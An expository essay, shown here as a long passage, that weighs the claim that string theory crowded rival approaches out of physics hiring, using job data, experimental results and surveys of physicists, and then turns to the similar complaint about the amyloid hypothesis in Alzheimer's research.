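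In *The Trouble With Physics*, a review of Smolin's book, Woit's proposed remedy is a deeper understanding of the mathematical structures behind the Standard Model, especially the theory of how symmetries act. He doubts that quantum gravity will produce useful data, though Smolin was more hopeful. Lindley calls Woit's and Smolin's remedies almost opposite, and infers that string theory did not yet face a wholly persuasive challenge. Their disagreement weakens the case for any particular successor more than it weakens Smolin's argument for variety, which is strongest when nobody knows where the next advance will come from.

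### No test, and no other way to get a job

The two books make a scientific charge, that string theory has no test, and a sociological one, that young theorists had to work on it to get a job. Either charge could be true without the other.

Critics and defenders agreed that string theory had no decisive test, but disagreed about what this meant. Polchinski attributed the lack of a test to the tiny scale at which gravity and quantum theory should meet. This scale, the Planck length, is about 10⁻³³ centimetres, and would have to be magnified a trillion trillion times to reach the size of an atom. Woit thought this explanation was misleading, because string theorists did not know what their theory implied even at the Planck length.

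Smolin argued that good theories have usually made contact with experiment within about a decade. Duff answered with counterexamples. Theorists predicted Bose-Einstein condensation, a state in which many atoms behave as one, in 1925, and experimenters confirmed it only in 1995. John Michell described something like a black hole in the 1780s, but good evidence began to accumulate only in the 1970s. These cases show that a long wait does not refute a theory, but they can't show that theories that go decades without experimental support usually prove correct, because Duff's list consists largely of ideas that did.

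The sociological charge relies on testimony and a plausible mechanism. First Things' *String orthodoxy* quotes Smolin's report that some young string theorists felt obliged to work on the theory, whether or not they believed it, because they saw it as "the ticket to a professorship". According to Woit's review, Smolin also says that universities ask 10 to 15 experts to assess a candidate for a permanent post, and that a few negative letters are enough to end the candidate's chances. Someone working on an unusual idea may not have that many qualified readers. A young theorist has only a couple of years between job applications. In *Why No “New Einstein”?*, a post about Smolin's essay of the same name, Woit concluded that spending them on a very speculative idea would probably be "suicidal" for a career.

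Smolin's most striking statistic was that American research universities had appointed only three assistant professors in 15 years to work on quantum gravity by methods other than strings, all in one research group. A British newspaper turned this into a claim that only three of hundreds of research appointments had gone to people outside string theory. Duff refuted the newspaper's version with examples from his own departments. Seven of the 12 people appointed by his department at Imperial College London since 1990 were not string theorists, and neither were the last two people given permanent posts in theoretical physics while he was at Michigan. But most theoretical physicists who are not string theorists do not work on quantum gravity either, so Duff's examples do not contradict Smolin's statistic.

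### What the hiring record shows

The best numbers come from an unlikely source. Physics Today's *Rumor Mills Spread Word on Who's Hot and Who's Hiring* describes how two frustrated postdocs at Boston University, John Terning and Michael Dugan, started a website in 1994 to track who was getting jobs in theoretical particle physics. Erich Poppitz of the University of Toronto used this "rumour mill" to count first faculty jobs by subfield from 1994 to 2017. A contributor to *Sociology of Physics*, a long thread on an internet forum, averaged the later counts for the United States and Canada:

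| Period | Hires per year | String theory hires per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| 2002–2004 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 2005–2007 | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| 2008–2010 | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| 2011–2013 | 12 | 2 | 17% |

*Which String Theorists Are You Complaining About?* reports that string theorists got more than half of these jobs in 1999. After the mid-2000s, their share ranged between a tenth and a quarter until the data end in 2017.

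The books cannot have started the decline, because the share had already dropped from a half to a third by 2002–2004. That drop was mostly due to departments hiring more of everyone else, with other hires rising from 9 to 16 a year while string hires fell only from 9 to 8. String hires fell more sharply after 2007, when the financial crisis cut hiring in general. They fell by two-thirds, and other hires by about a third. Critical books may have contributed to the sharper fall, but so may the lack of new results as exciting as those of the 1990s.

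The yearly numbers are small and easy to overinterpret. Hiring one more string theorist a year in 2008–2010 would have raised the share from 15% to 23%. The rumour mill also misses jobs. In the discussion below Woit's *Particle Theory Job Market*, the string theorist Frederik Denef wrote that three of his group's postdocs had just found faculty posts, in Alberta, Austin and Milan. Other commenters mentioned teaching colleges that the site does not cover.

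String theory's rivals gained little from the decline. In 2012, Woit wrote in *Latest from the Rumor Mill* that the jobs were going almost entirely to cosmologists and to phenomenologists, who build models that experiments can test. He said that departments still hired only in a few areas that everyone agreed were "hot", and that anyone outside them had no chance of a permanent post in the United States.

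Smolin's complaint was about quantum gravity, so particle physics as a whole is also the wrong denominator for it. The forum thread provides a rough alternative by counting papers in a physics database. In 2006 a search for string and related terms found 1,029 papers, and one for loop quantum gravity and its relatives found 77, so string theory had 93% of the combined total. In 2012 the counts were 855 and 163, or 84%. These figures leave out other rivals, and many of the string papers apply the theory's methods to other problems. Even so, they suggest that string theory remained far larger than its best-known competitor after it had lost most of its share of new jobs.

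### Who counts as a string theorist?

Poppitz sorted people into three groups: string theory, lattice calculations (which simulate the strong force numerically), and everything else. He wrote in a comment under Woit's post that he sometimes split one person between groups and that "some subjectivity definitely creeps in".

The judgement is hard because much of what string theorists do involves no strings. *Most of String Theory Is Not String Pheno* (2016) explains that many of them study the general behaviour of physical theories, and that this work would stand even if string theory did not describe nature. It found no statistics on how many people do each kind of work, so it sorted the talks at Strings, the field's main annual conference. Most of them used nothing unique to string theory. A count of people who work on strings will therefore miss many who call themselves string theorists,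 and many whom the critics had in mind.

*Which String Theorists Are You Complaining About?* argues that "string friendliness" outlasted the hiring boom. Physicists who became known for string theory are still widely respected, so whatever they turn to becomes fashionable and their students find jobs more easily. Other physicists use string theory's tools and vocabulary but know the rival approaches mainly through simplified criticisms of them. Supporters of those approaches can therefore feel that string theorists still run the field, even in years when hardly any string theorists are hired.

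This is believable and would help explain why the rivals gained so little from string theory's decline. But nobody has measured string friendliness, and the term is loose enough to cover almost anyone. According to the post itself, a critic who objects to string friendliness is asking departments to penalise everyone who respects at least one former string theorist.

### "Voting with their feet"

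Defenders mainly replied that physicists had chosen string theory because it was producing results. In *Guest Post* (2007), Polchinski describes the concentration on string theory as "overwhelmingly" a scientific judgement by a very diverse group. He argued that string theorists could move to other fields, and would have done so if they had not thought strings the most promising direction. In his view, talent was instead moving towards string theory, as cosmologists and particle physicists took up its ideas. Duff named Nobel laureates who had dropped other work to study string theory, including Murray Gell-Mann, Weinberg and David Gross, and wrote that most bright young people were "voting with their feet".

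This argument is more convincing for the mid-1980s than for 1999. In the mid-1980s string theory offered little career advantage. Its pioneers had struggled to find posts, and according to *Unstrung* (2007) the Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow campaigned, unsuccessfully, to keep string theorists out of his department at Harvard. People who switched to string theory then were probably responding to the physics. By 1999 string theorists were getting half the jobs, so a student might have chosen the subject for its scientific promise or for the job prospects, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. The later decline in hiring gives the defenders some support, because a group that firmly controlled appointments should not have lost most of its share within ten years.

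Both men conceded part of the sociological criticism. Polchinski called the convergence on an unproven idea "remarkable" and thought it reasonable to worry that younger string theorists, trained in little else, might find it harder to change fields. Duff agreed that string theory was "not immune from the pressure to conform", especially in the United States, though he thought other subjects were no better. He advised critics to win the argument by publishing a better theory, but this is harder for researchers who cannot get a post.

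Duff also warned that the criticism was doing harm. Shortly after an adviser on European research policy praised Smolin's book, two European networks for string theory lost their funding, and a British research council was rejecting string theory proposals without review. He gave no evidence that the book caused either decision.

Smolin, replying to Polchinski in 2007, said he had never wanted to "kill" string theory, only the attitude that it was the "only game in town". He thought they really disagreed about how long physicists should keep putting a large part of their resources into such a risky bet. Polchinski had already granted that a conclusive test might be far off, and neither named a date.

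## What string theory and its rivals have delivered since 2006

Twenty years after Smolin's and Woit's books, neither string theory nor any rival has passed a decisive experimental test as a theory of quantum gravity. Both sides have produced results, but both also had hopes that experiments did not bear out.

### Supersymmetry and the Large Hadron Collider

Superstring theory includes supersymmetry, which pairs every known type of particle with a partner of different spin. Andriot (2026) recalls in *Dark energy from string theory* that physicists in the mid-1990s hoped the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN would soon discover supersymmetry. One reason for this hope did not depend on string theory. Quantum corrections tend to push the mass of the Higgs boson far above its actual value, and partner particles would cancel most of these corrections, but only if they were not much heavier than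 the Higgs.

The LHC has run since 2010 and has found no supersymmetric partners. In the simplest models, its searches rule out partners of the gluon lighter than about 2 TeV, roughly 16 times the mass of the Higgs. This badly weakens the argument from the Higgs mass. It does not refute string theory, because the theory does not fix the partners' masses and would allow them to be trillions of times heavier.

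Anyone who expected the LHC to find partners should still be less confident in string theory after this result. Suppose a physicist gave the theory even odds in 2009, and put the chance of finding partners at 50% if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. The chance of finding none was then 50% if the theory was right and 80% if it was wrong, so the physicist's confidence should fall to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or 38%. Someone who had always expected very heavy partners would hardly need to change their mind.

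A more recent paper, *How to Falsify String Theory at a Collider*, names a kind of particle that no known string model contains and conjectures that no string model can contain it. In the comments below Woit's *This Week's Hype, etc*, a reader objected that a conjecture is not a fact. Woit replied that if a discovery ruled out the known models, string theorists would simply look for new ones. He recalled a claim that string theory could not produce a universe with fewer than three dimensions, which someone quickly disproved by constructing an example.

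### Holography and collision calculations

The equivalence Maldacena found in 1997 between a theory with gravity and one without it is now called the holographic correspondence. Physicists mainly use it to translate hard problems into easier ones. When the forces in the theory without gravity are too strong to calculate with the usual series of corrections, the equivalent problem in the theory with gravity is often simple enough to solve.

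Theorists used holographic duality to find the viscosity of a hot, strongly interacting fluid by calculating how a black hole absorbs gravitational waves. The ratio of viscosity to entropy density was 1/4π, or about 0.08 in natural units. Experiments that melt atomic nuclei into a soup of quarks and gluons suggest a value between about one and three times that, far lower than for any ordinary liquid. The agreement is impressive but approximate, because nobody has found the exact gravitational counterpart of the theory of quarks and gluons. Physicists once conjectured that 1/4π was a lower limit for all fluids, but later found holographic fluids below it.

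String theory has also helped physicists predict what happens when particles collide. The traditional method adds up diagrams, one for each way the particles can interact. Even in the first approximation, two gluons turning into four require 220 diagrams, and two turning into eight require more than ten million. In 2003 Edward Witten related such collisions to a type of string theory, and later work produced ways to calculate complicated collisions from simpler ones. Experimenters at the LHC need these predictions to tell ordinary collisions from new physics. An older result from string theory, the Kawai–Lewellen–Tye relation of 1986, expresses collisions between gravitons as products of simpler collisions between gluons. Since 2019 theorists have used methods derived from it to calculate how two black holes deflect each other, which can improve models of gravitational-wave signals.

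By the count in *Most of String Theory Is Not String Pheno*, two-thirds of the talks at the 2015 Strings conference were about quantum field theory and general methods of calculation, neither of which depends on whether nature is made of strings.

### The swampland and dark energy

Cumrun Vafa of Harvard began the swampland programme in 2005 in response to the landscape problem. The programme tries to identify universes that look consistent but that no theory of quantum gravity could produce. If it ruled out enough universes, string theory might make predictions after all.

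Its best-known proposal concerns dark energy. In string theory the energy of empty space, V, depends on fields that describe, among other things, the size and shape of the extra dimensions. Dark energy stays constant only if the fields rest at a point where V is positive and its slope is zero. In 2018 Vafa and colleagues conjectured that

|slope of V| ≥ c × V

where c is a positive number of order one in suitable units. A positive V then always has a slope, so the fields must roll downhill and dark energy must change. Quanta Magazine's *Dark Energy May Be Incompatible With String Theory* (2018) reported that in all the simple, viable string universes studied so far, dark energy was either diminishing or had a stable negative value.

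The conjecture exposed a weakness in earlier claims about the landscape. According to Andriot, nobody has yet constructed a well-controlled string universe with constant positive dark energy, because some corrections are always unknown, uncalculated or too large. The famous 10^500 solutions have no dark energy, and theorists only hoped to modify them to include it. But other string theorists quickly argued that the conjecture was too strong, and the version that has survived testing applies only at extreme values of the fields.

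Astronomers describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its density, which is exactly −1 if the density never changes. In 2024 and 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps the positions of millions of galaxies, reported hints that w varies. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) says the results suggest that dark energy has thinned by roughly 10% over the last several billion years. Vafa told Physics Magazine that he was "very excited". The cosmologist Rocky Kolb found the claim more believable than a year earlier but saw "no compelling theoretical reason" for dark energy to change.

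The evidence that dark energy changes over time has since weakened slightly. Physicists measure such evidence in sigma. A three-sigma result would arise by chance about once in 370 tries, and they usually ask for five sigma, or about one in 1.7 million. Combining DESI's map with the afterglow of the Big Bang gave 3.1 sigma in 2025. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, added a new measurement of distant hydrogen and got 2.7, or 3.2 with supernovae (exploding stars) included. The largest effect had come from one supernova survey, which gave 4.2 sigma until the survey team recalibrated its data and got 3.2. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, found between 2.1 and 3.7, depending on the supernovae and the formula for w. *Supernovae Unite* (2026), which merges two large supernova samples, reports 3.3 sigma by one statistical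 method but only a weak preference by another. Mukherjee and More (2026), in *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*, left out the afterglow, added measurements of how matter bends light, and got 2.4. All these results use DESI's map, so they are not independent confirmations.

The pattern in the data is also awkward for the simplest string models. Most analyses assume that w changes in a straight line as the universe grows:

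w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. *Supernovae Unite* puts w₀ at −0.861 and w_a at −0.60. When the universe was half its present size, w was therefore −0.861 − 0.30, or about −1.16. Below −1, dark energy becomes denser as space expands, which a field rolling downhill cannot do by itself. Andriot describes models in which the field also interacts with matter and can imitate this behaviour. The straight line might also be the wrong formula.

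If dark energy is changing, Vafa will have made a risky and successful prediction. That success would not favour string theory over other theories, because cosmologists had proposed rolling fields in 1988 without using strings. If dark energy is constant, the 2018 conjecture is wrong, but string theorists who never accepted it would lose nothing. Woit expects nothing from the programme, and in *Will We Ever Prove String Theory?* calls string theory as a unified theory "a dead subject".

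A bolder idea from the same programme may be easier to test. *The Phenomenology of the Dark Dimension and Non-Supersymmetric Strings* (2026) describes a scenario in which one extra dimension is about a micron across, so gravity would depart from Newton's law at that distance. Laboratory experiments have confirmed the law down to about 50 microns and would have to probe much shorter distances to test the scenario. Andriot notes that the scenario extrapolates from swampland conjectures instead of starting from a concrete string model, so ruling it out would count mainly against the extrapolation.

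### Do general principles lead to strings?

Other theorists have tried to support string theory without experiments, by showing that few alternatives are consistent. This revives the bootstrap of the 1960s. Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025), in *Strings from Almost Nothing*, start with the amplitude, a function A(s, t) that gives the likelihood of a collision. Here s is the square of the collision energy and t measures the momentum the particles exchange. They require that probabilities make sense, that particles interact locally and that the amplitude obeys special relativity. They work only in the first approximation, without quantum corrections, and add two assumptions:

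- Ultrasoftness: when the particles exchange a fixed, large enough momentum, the amplitude falls faster than any power of the energy as the energy grows.
- Minimal zeros: the contribution of each exchanged particle level vanishes only at values of t where consistency forces it to.

The proof uses the places where these contributions vanish. Ultrasoftness forces infinitely many zeros on the amplitude at high energies. The contribution of each level is a polynomial in t, and a polynomial is fixed, up to a constant, once all its zeros are known. Minimality guarantees that there are no others. At level n the contribution must then be

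(t + 1)(t + 2) … (t + n) / n!

At level 2, for example, it is (t + 1)(t + 2)/2, which is zero at t = −1 and t = −2. Adding up all the levels gives the Veneziano amplitude, the 1968 formula that string theory began with. A similar argument gives the corresponding formula for closed strings, whose interactions include gravity.

This result is striking, but it depends heavily on the extra assumptions. Cheung and colleagues call minimal zeros their "least conservative condition", and assuming ultrasoftness excludes ordinary quantum field theories at the outset. An earlier uniqueness argument relied on a different assumption about the zeros, which many consistent amplitudes turned out to violate. In *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap*, Wan, Wang and Zhou (2026) asked whether, without such conditions, the Veneziano amplitude gives the smallest possible value of a number that describes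 how particles interact at low energies. In numerical tests it came within about one part in ten thousand of the limit. But they then constructed two other amplitudes that passed their consistency conditions, had the same particle masses and gave a lower value. The Veneziano amplitude became the unique minimum only when they required amplitudes to fall off exponentially, as string amplitudes do.

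Woit had attacked an earlier paper of this kind after a press release said that it pointed to string theory's "inevitability". He complained of hype that presented string theory as the "only possibility", but declined to explain his objection in detail. A commenter objected that the results cover only the simplest amplitudes and would be more impressive if they included quantum corrections or M-theory. Woit is right that "only possibility" overstates what anyone has proved. But he goes too far in dismissing the work as nonsense, because it shows which properties set strings apart. It cannot show that nature has those properties, and Cheung and colleagues accept that experiments may never settle whether it does.

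### What the rivals achieved

Smolin had argued that researchers on rival theories needed secure places to work, and by 2006 some had them at the Perimeter Institute and several European and American universities. In loop quantum gravity, one of these rivals, area comes in indivisible units, the smallest about 10⁻⁶⁹ square metres. Theorists have used the approach to derive the formula for black hole entropy, after adjusting one free number, and simplified models suggest that the Big Bang was a bounce from an earlier contracting universe. Theorists have not yet shown that the full theory reproduces general relativity at ordinary distances, whereas string theory includes gravity from the start.

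Smolin and others hoped to test such ideas with light from distant explosions. If space is grainy, energetic light might travel slightly slower than other light, by a fraction equal to its energy divided by the Planck energy, the scale at which quantum gravity should matter. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope detected a photon of 31 GeV, about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the Planck energy, from a burst over seven billion light years away. Over that journey the delay should be about a second, allowing for the expansion of space, but the photon arrived less than 0.9 seconds after the burst began. Later observations tightened the limit about tenfold and ruled out the simplest models. But loop quantum gravity never clearly predicted the delay, so its supporters could keep the theory, just as string theorists could keep theirs after the LHC.

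Asymptotic safety keeps gravity as a quantum field theory. Weinberg suggested in the 1970s that the growth of gravity's effective strength with energy might stop. In a simple version, the strength at energy E is

g = GE² / (1 + GE²/g*)

where G is Newton's constant and g* is the limiting value. At low energies g is close to GE², as in ordinary gravity, and at very high energies it levels off at g*. The theory would then need only a finite number of measurements. Approximate calculations keep finding such a limit, but nobody has proved that it exists.

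Asymptotic safety has the rivals' best claim to a successful prediction. In 2010 Mikhail Shaposhnikov and Christof Wetterich used it to predict a Higgs mass of about 126 GeV, and two years later CERN found the particle at 125 GeV. String theory has made no comparable prediction. But Shaposhnikov and Wetterich assumed that no new particles exist up to the Planck energy, and other assumptions about the Higgs at that energy give almost the same mass without asymptotic safety.

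Causal set theory, which builds spacetime out of discrete events, also has a partial success. By the early 1990s, Rafael Sorkin had argued that dark energy should fluctuate by about one divided by the square root of the number of events in the universe's history. With about 10²⁴⁰ events, that gives 10⁻¹²⁰ in Planck units, close to the value astronomers inferred after 1998. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and detailed models have struggled to match observations. Still, evidence that dark energy changes could encourage a rival of string theory as well.

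### Surveys of physicists

Two recent surveys asked physicists which theory of quantum gravity is the best candidate. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) reports responses from 85 of the 151 participants at a 2024 conference on black holes. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,675 responses to an open online questionnaire that Physics Magazine ran in summer 2025.

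| Best candidate | Copenhagen, 2024 (78 answers) | Physics Magazine, 2025 (1,664 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| String theory or M-theory | 21% | 18.9% |
| Loop quantum gravity | 6% | 12.7% |
| Asymptotic safety | 8% | 5.3% |
| Three smaller programmes | 5% | 5.1% |
| Gravity is not quantum | 9% | 17.7% |
| Other | 27% | 11.5% |
| No opinion | 24% | 28.7% |

String theory leads in both surveys but falls well short of a majority of all respondents. Counting only those who chose one of the listed quantum theories, it had 52% in Copenhagen and 45% in the larger survey. In the larger survey it led loop quantum gravity by about three to two, whereas string papers outnumbered loop papers by five to one in 2012. Opinion among physicists therefore seems more divided than their research.

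The samples limit what we can conclude. People chose whether to answer the online survey, and many who did so do not work on gravity. The Copenhagen sample is so small that one vote changes string theory's share by more than a percentage point. No similar survey exists from before 2006, so we cannot tell whether support has fallen.

The larger survey shows that string theorists' results have persuaded some physicists more than others. Many experts regard holography as proof that black holes do not destroy information. Only 30.5% of respondents thought the information survives in the radiation black holes emit, but 172 people chose both that answer and string theory. About 96 would have done so if the two answers were unrelated.

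### How much should by-products count?

Defenders can say that holography and the collision methods justify the effort put into string theory. A commenter on Woit's post argued that string theory might never describe the real world but was still a great laboratory for quantum field theory. Zohar Komargodski works on this side of the subject, having moved from strings to field theory early on. In an interview that Woit quotes, he says the claims of the 1980s, when some expected string theory to explain the electron's mass soon, turned out to be "completely false". He still thinks the field is in an ordinary slow period.

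Critics value the same work differently. In a passage quoted in *Most of String Theory Is Not String Pheno*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder calls the use of string theory in field theory fruitful but says it has nothing to do with string theory as a theory of quantum gravity. Joseph Conlon, who tries to connect string theory to observations, is harsher, writing in a comment there that people choose formal topics because they want areas "permanently safe" from data.

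The two sides also disagree about whether the by-products required string theory. The Kawai–Lewellen–Tye relation came directly from it. But in 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a one-line formula for a large class of gluon collisions without using string theory. Field theorists might therefore have developed some of the later methods anyway, especially if more of them had been hired.

The rivals' record also does not show what they would have achieved with more support. They have had secure institutional homes for twenty years without producing a decisive test, which suggests that lack of support was not their only problem. But they had far fewer people than string theory as a whole, and a small group can easily miss what a larger one would find. The comparison depends on which string theorists we count. The 2015 conference on loop quantum gravity, the best-known rival, had 190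 participants, while the one for string theorists who try to describe the real world had 130, so by that measure the rival was already at least as large.

If an experiment confirmed asymptotic safety, string theory's critics would have a strong case that departments had backed the wrong programme, while a discovery of strings would vindicate its defenders. Without such an experiment, no one can tell from the results whether concentrating on string theory was a waste or a sensible bet.

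## The amyloid hypothesis and the complaint that it crowded out rivals, 1984 to 2019

The amyloid hypothesis is the claim that build-up of the protein fragment amyloid-beta starts the chain of events that causes Alzheimer's disease. Unlike string theory, which critics said nobody could test, it was tested many times, and by 2019 nearly every drug trial based on it had failed. Critics of the hypothesis said its supporters had kept rivals short of money, publications and jobs for decades, and a misconduct scandal later led some to say that it rested on fraud. But it also had strong genetic evidence behind it, which made the failures hard to interpret.

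### From a protein fragment to dementia

In 1906 the German psychiatrist Alois Alzheimer examined the brain of a woman who had died in her fifties with dementia. He found plaques, which are clumps of protein between nerve cells, and tangles, which are twisted fibres inside the cells. Tangles consist of tau, a protein that normally helps support a cell's internal structure. Plaques consist mainly of amyloid-beta, which comes from a larger molecule called the amyloid precursor protein (APP).

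Reitz (2012), in *Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*, gives the proposed order of events as amyloid first, then tangles, cell death and dementia. In more detail, the steps are:

1. An enzyme called beta-secretase cuts APP and leaves a stub, C99, which is 99 amino acids long.
2. A second enzyme, gamma-secretase, cuts the stub and releases amyloid-beta. Most of the fragments are 40 amino acids long, but some have 42, and these clump more easily.
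3. If the brain makes too much amyloid-beta or clears too little, the fragments stick together. They form small soluble clusters, called oligomers, and larger insoluble plaques.
4. The build-up makes tau tangles worsen and spread through the brain.
5. Nerve cells lose their connections and die, usually starting in regions that handle memory.

A drug could in principle interrupt the cascade by blocking either cut or by clearing amyloid-beta afterwards. Companies tried all three.

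### What the genes showed

In 1984 George Glenner and Caine Wong, at the University of California, San Diego, identified amyloid-beta in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease and of people with Down syndrome. This was an important clue because people with Down syndrome have a third copy of chromosome 21, which carries the APP gene. About 15% of them have Alzheimer's by age 40 and two-thirds by 60, according to Schneider-Joseph's *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis*. The extra chromosome carries many other genes, but people in a few families have an extra copy of APP without Down syndrome, and they also develop the disease early.

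Stronger evidence came from the family of Carol Jennings, a schoolteacher in Nottingham whose father and several aunts and uncles had developed Alzheimer's in their mid-fifties. Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's?* recounts that Jennings answered an advertisement that the geneticist John Hardy's team in London had placed in a charity newsletter. The team found a mutation in the family's APP gene and published it in 1991. The following year, Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out the "amyloid cascade hypothesis" in *Science*. Hardy later explained that since amyloid caused the disease in this family, it might do so in every patient.

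In 1995 geneticists found that mutations in two more genes, presenilin 1 and presenilin 2, cause early Alzheimer's. The presenilins turned out to form the cutting part of gamma-secretase. So all three genes known to directly cause the disease affect how the brain makes amyloid-beta, and the harmful mutations raise its level. In 2012 researchers in Iceland described a rare APP variant that makes the first cut less likely and lowers amyloid-beta production by about 40% in cultured cells. The variant was about five times as common in people who had reached 85 without Alzheimer's as in patients, which indicates that it protects against the disease.

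Critics accept these findings but doubt that they apply to most patients. *In 2024, the amyloid-cascade-hypothesis still remains a working hypothesis* (Behl, 2024) puts the inherited early forms at under 5% of cases. Until the 1970s, many doctors regarded dementia in old age as a different condition from Alzheimer's disease. Behl argues that merging the two, which a short 1976 editorial proposed, led the field to explain a common disease of ageing by a rare inherited one. Schneider-Joseph, an engineer who spent six months studying the research, replies that the two forms look alike in detail. In both, amyloid appears first in the same brain networks, and tau misfolds into the same shape, although it can take at least seven others in human disease. This makes a shared cause likely but doesn't show that the same fault starts the process in both.

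A less familiar objection is that the genes affect more than amyloid-beta. The Icelandic variant reduces the first cut, so it also lowers C99, and some presenilin mutations let C99 accumulate. The genetics is therefore very good evidence that how the brain processes APP matters, but weaker evidence about which product does the harm. There is also at least one serious claim that these genes act by another route, although Schneider-Joseph knows of none. Ralph Nixon, who has studied a rival explanation since the 1990s, reported in 2010 that presenilin 1 mutations disrupt lysosomes, the compartments in which cells break down waste.

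### Plaques without dementia

The oldest evidence against the hypothesis is that many people have plaques but no dementia. According to Behl, 30 to 40% of older people with normal cognition have them. Among patients, the severity of symptoms correlates poorly with the amount of amyloid and much better with the amount and location of tau. The location of plaques doesn't match the early damage either. The disease first damages the hippocampus and a neighbouring region, which have relatively few plaques, while the frontal cortex collects plaques early but loses few cells until later.

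Supporters explain all this by saying that amyloid builds up for 15 to 20 years before tau spreads and symptoms begin, so many healthy people should have plaques. If 2% of older people started to accumulate amyloid each year, symptoms followed 15 years later, and nobody died in the meantime, 30% would have amyloid without symptoms at any given moment. This is close to the observed figure.

But harmless plaques would produce the same figure. Studies that follow people over time are more informative. Schneider-Joseph cites one in which healthy people with more amyloid were much more likely to show abnormal tau within five years. This supports the cascade but doesn't prove it, since some earlier fault could cause both. Hardy and Higgins themselves wrote in 1992 that amyloid deposition "occurs as an acute response to neuronal injury". Guth (2026) says in *The highest clinical trial failure rate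 for any disease in modern medicine* that their successors mostly ignored that possibility.

### The trials that failed

In 1999 the company Elan developed a vaccine that prompted the immune system to attack amyloid-beta. It worked well in mice, but Elan stopped the human trial in 2002 because some patients developed dangerous brain inflammation. Researchers later examined the brains of eight vaccinated patients who had died. Those whose plaques had almost disappeared had still progressed to severe dementia.

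Several large trials of other drugs followed. The table shows how many points patients lost on a test of memory and thinking in three of these trials, each lasting about a year and a half, with separate figures where a trial used two doses. The trials used different versions of the test, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Drug and year of report | How it acts | Patients | Points lost on placebo | Points lost on the drug |
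|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semagacestat, 2013 | Blocks the second cut | 1,537 | 6.4 | 7.5 and 7.8 |
| Solanezumab, 2018 | Binds loose amyloid-beta | 2,129 | 7.44 | 6.65 |
| Verubecestat, 2018 | Blocks the first cut | 1,958 | 7.7 | 7.9 and 8.0 |

Solanezumab is an antibody that Eli Lilly designed to capture amyloid-beta before it forms plaques. Two trials had failed, but patients with mild dementia had seemed to do slightly better, so the company ran a third with only such patients, using scans or spinal fluid to confirm that they all had amyloid. They received an infusion every four weeks, and the main endpoint was the change in their score on a 90-point cognitive test after 80 weeks. Patients on solanezumab worsened by about 0.8 points less than those on placebo. The margin of error ran from a benefit of 1.7 points to a harm of 0.1, so the difference could have been due to chance.

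Merck tested verubecestat, a daily pill, in people with mild to moderate disease. The drug cut amyloid-beta in spinal fluid by more than 60%, so it reached its target. But it did not slow decline on either of the trial's main endpoints, the thinking test and a measure of everyday abilities such as dressing and shopping. Merck stopped the trial early, in 2017, after its independent monitors saw virtually no chance of success. Merck also tested verubecestat in 1,454 people with memory problems who did not yet have dementia, and those on the higher dose got worse faster than those on placebo. That result counts against the usual defence that treatment had come too late.

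That result does not refute the hypothesis, because beta-secretase also cuts other proteins that the brain needs. Guth notes that scientists had published warnings about this before companies began the later trials of such drugs. Semagacestat similarly blocks an enzyme with many other functions, and patients on the higher dose lost more of their everyday abilities than those on placebo.

The failed trials count more heavily against the hypothesis if the drugs removed plaques, and the two sides disagree about whether they did. The neuroscientist Rachael Neve has written that at least two dozen trials cleared amyloid without improving cognition. Schneider-Joseph says that the early antibodies failed to clear plaques. He is right about solanezumab, which hardly changed them, and verubecestat reduced them only slightly. Trials of these two drugs showed that lowering amyloid-beta production or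 capturing loose fragments did not help people who already had symptoms, but not what removing most of the plaques would do. Some vaccinated patients did lose their plaques, but there were too few of them to settle that question.

Investors and patients saw mostly failed trials. Guth examined the 12 largest trials to finish since 2010, 11 of which targeted amyloid, and found that companies had stopped 10 of the 12 for futility or lack of efficacy. Critics often quote a 99.6% failure rate, because regulators approved only one of the 244 compounds that companies tested between 2002 and 2012. That drug, memantine, eases symptoms but does no more. The rate is less damning than it sounds, though, because it covers drugs of every kind. Pfizer left Alzheimer's research in 2018. In March 2019 Biogen halted two large trials of aducanumab, an antibody that did remove plaques, after an early analysis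 predicted they would fail. The company later disputed that prediction.

Cholesterol drugs had also disappointed before statins worked, so it was reasonable to keep testing amyloid. Researchers' views changed little after the failures, which was harder to justify. Guth describes a study of 445 articles that cited Hardy and Higgins's 1992 paper between its publication and 2019. About 35% cited it approvingly, 62% cited it neutrally, and only a few expressed doubt.

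### The "cabal"

In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley published an investigation in STAT, a medical news site, based on more than two dozen interviews. Several scientists told her that a "cabal" controlled Alzheimer's research. Begley wrote that the amyloid camp was neither organised nor malicious, and that its members sincerely believed they were backing the best route to a drug. She also described obstacles that scientists with rival hypotheses faced at every stage of their careers.

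Ruth Itzhaki of the University of Manchester found a herpes virus in the brains of Alzheimer's patients in 1991. Nearly half a dozen journals rejected the paper before a less prominent one accepted it. A reviewer of a later grant proposal complained that few of her papers had appeared in the most highly regarded journals. In 2004 Itzhaki applied for a fellowship meant for work that challenged orthodoxy. One of the four reviewers gave her top marks, but two dismissed the idea, and she did not get the fellowship.

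Younger researchers had more to lose. Malú Tansey, who studied inflammation, recalled that at her first university talk, in 2002, a senior colleague stood up and said her subject had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. Tansey later worked mainly on Parkinson's disease. Others never entered the field. In 2015 Kyle Travaglini, then a graduate student at Stanford, asked two professors about working on Alzheimer's. He told Quanta Magazine that they said amyloid drugs would work within two or three years, and he wrote his thesis on the lung instead.

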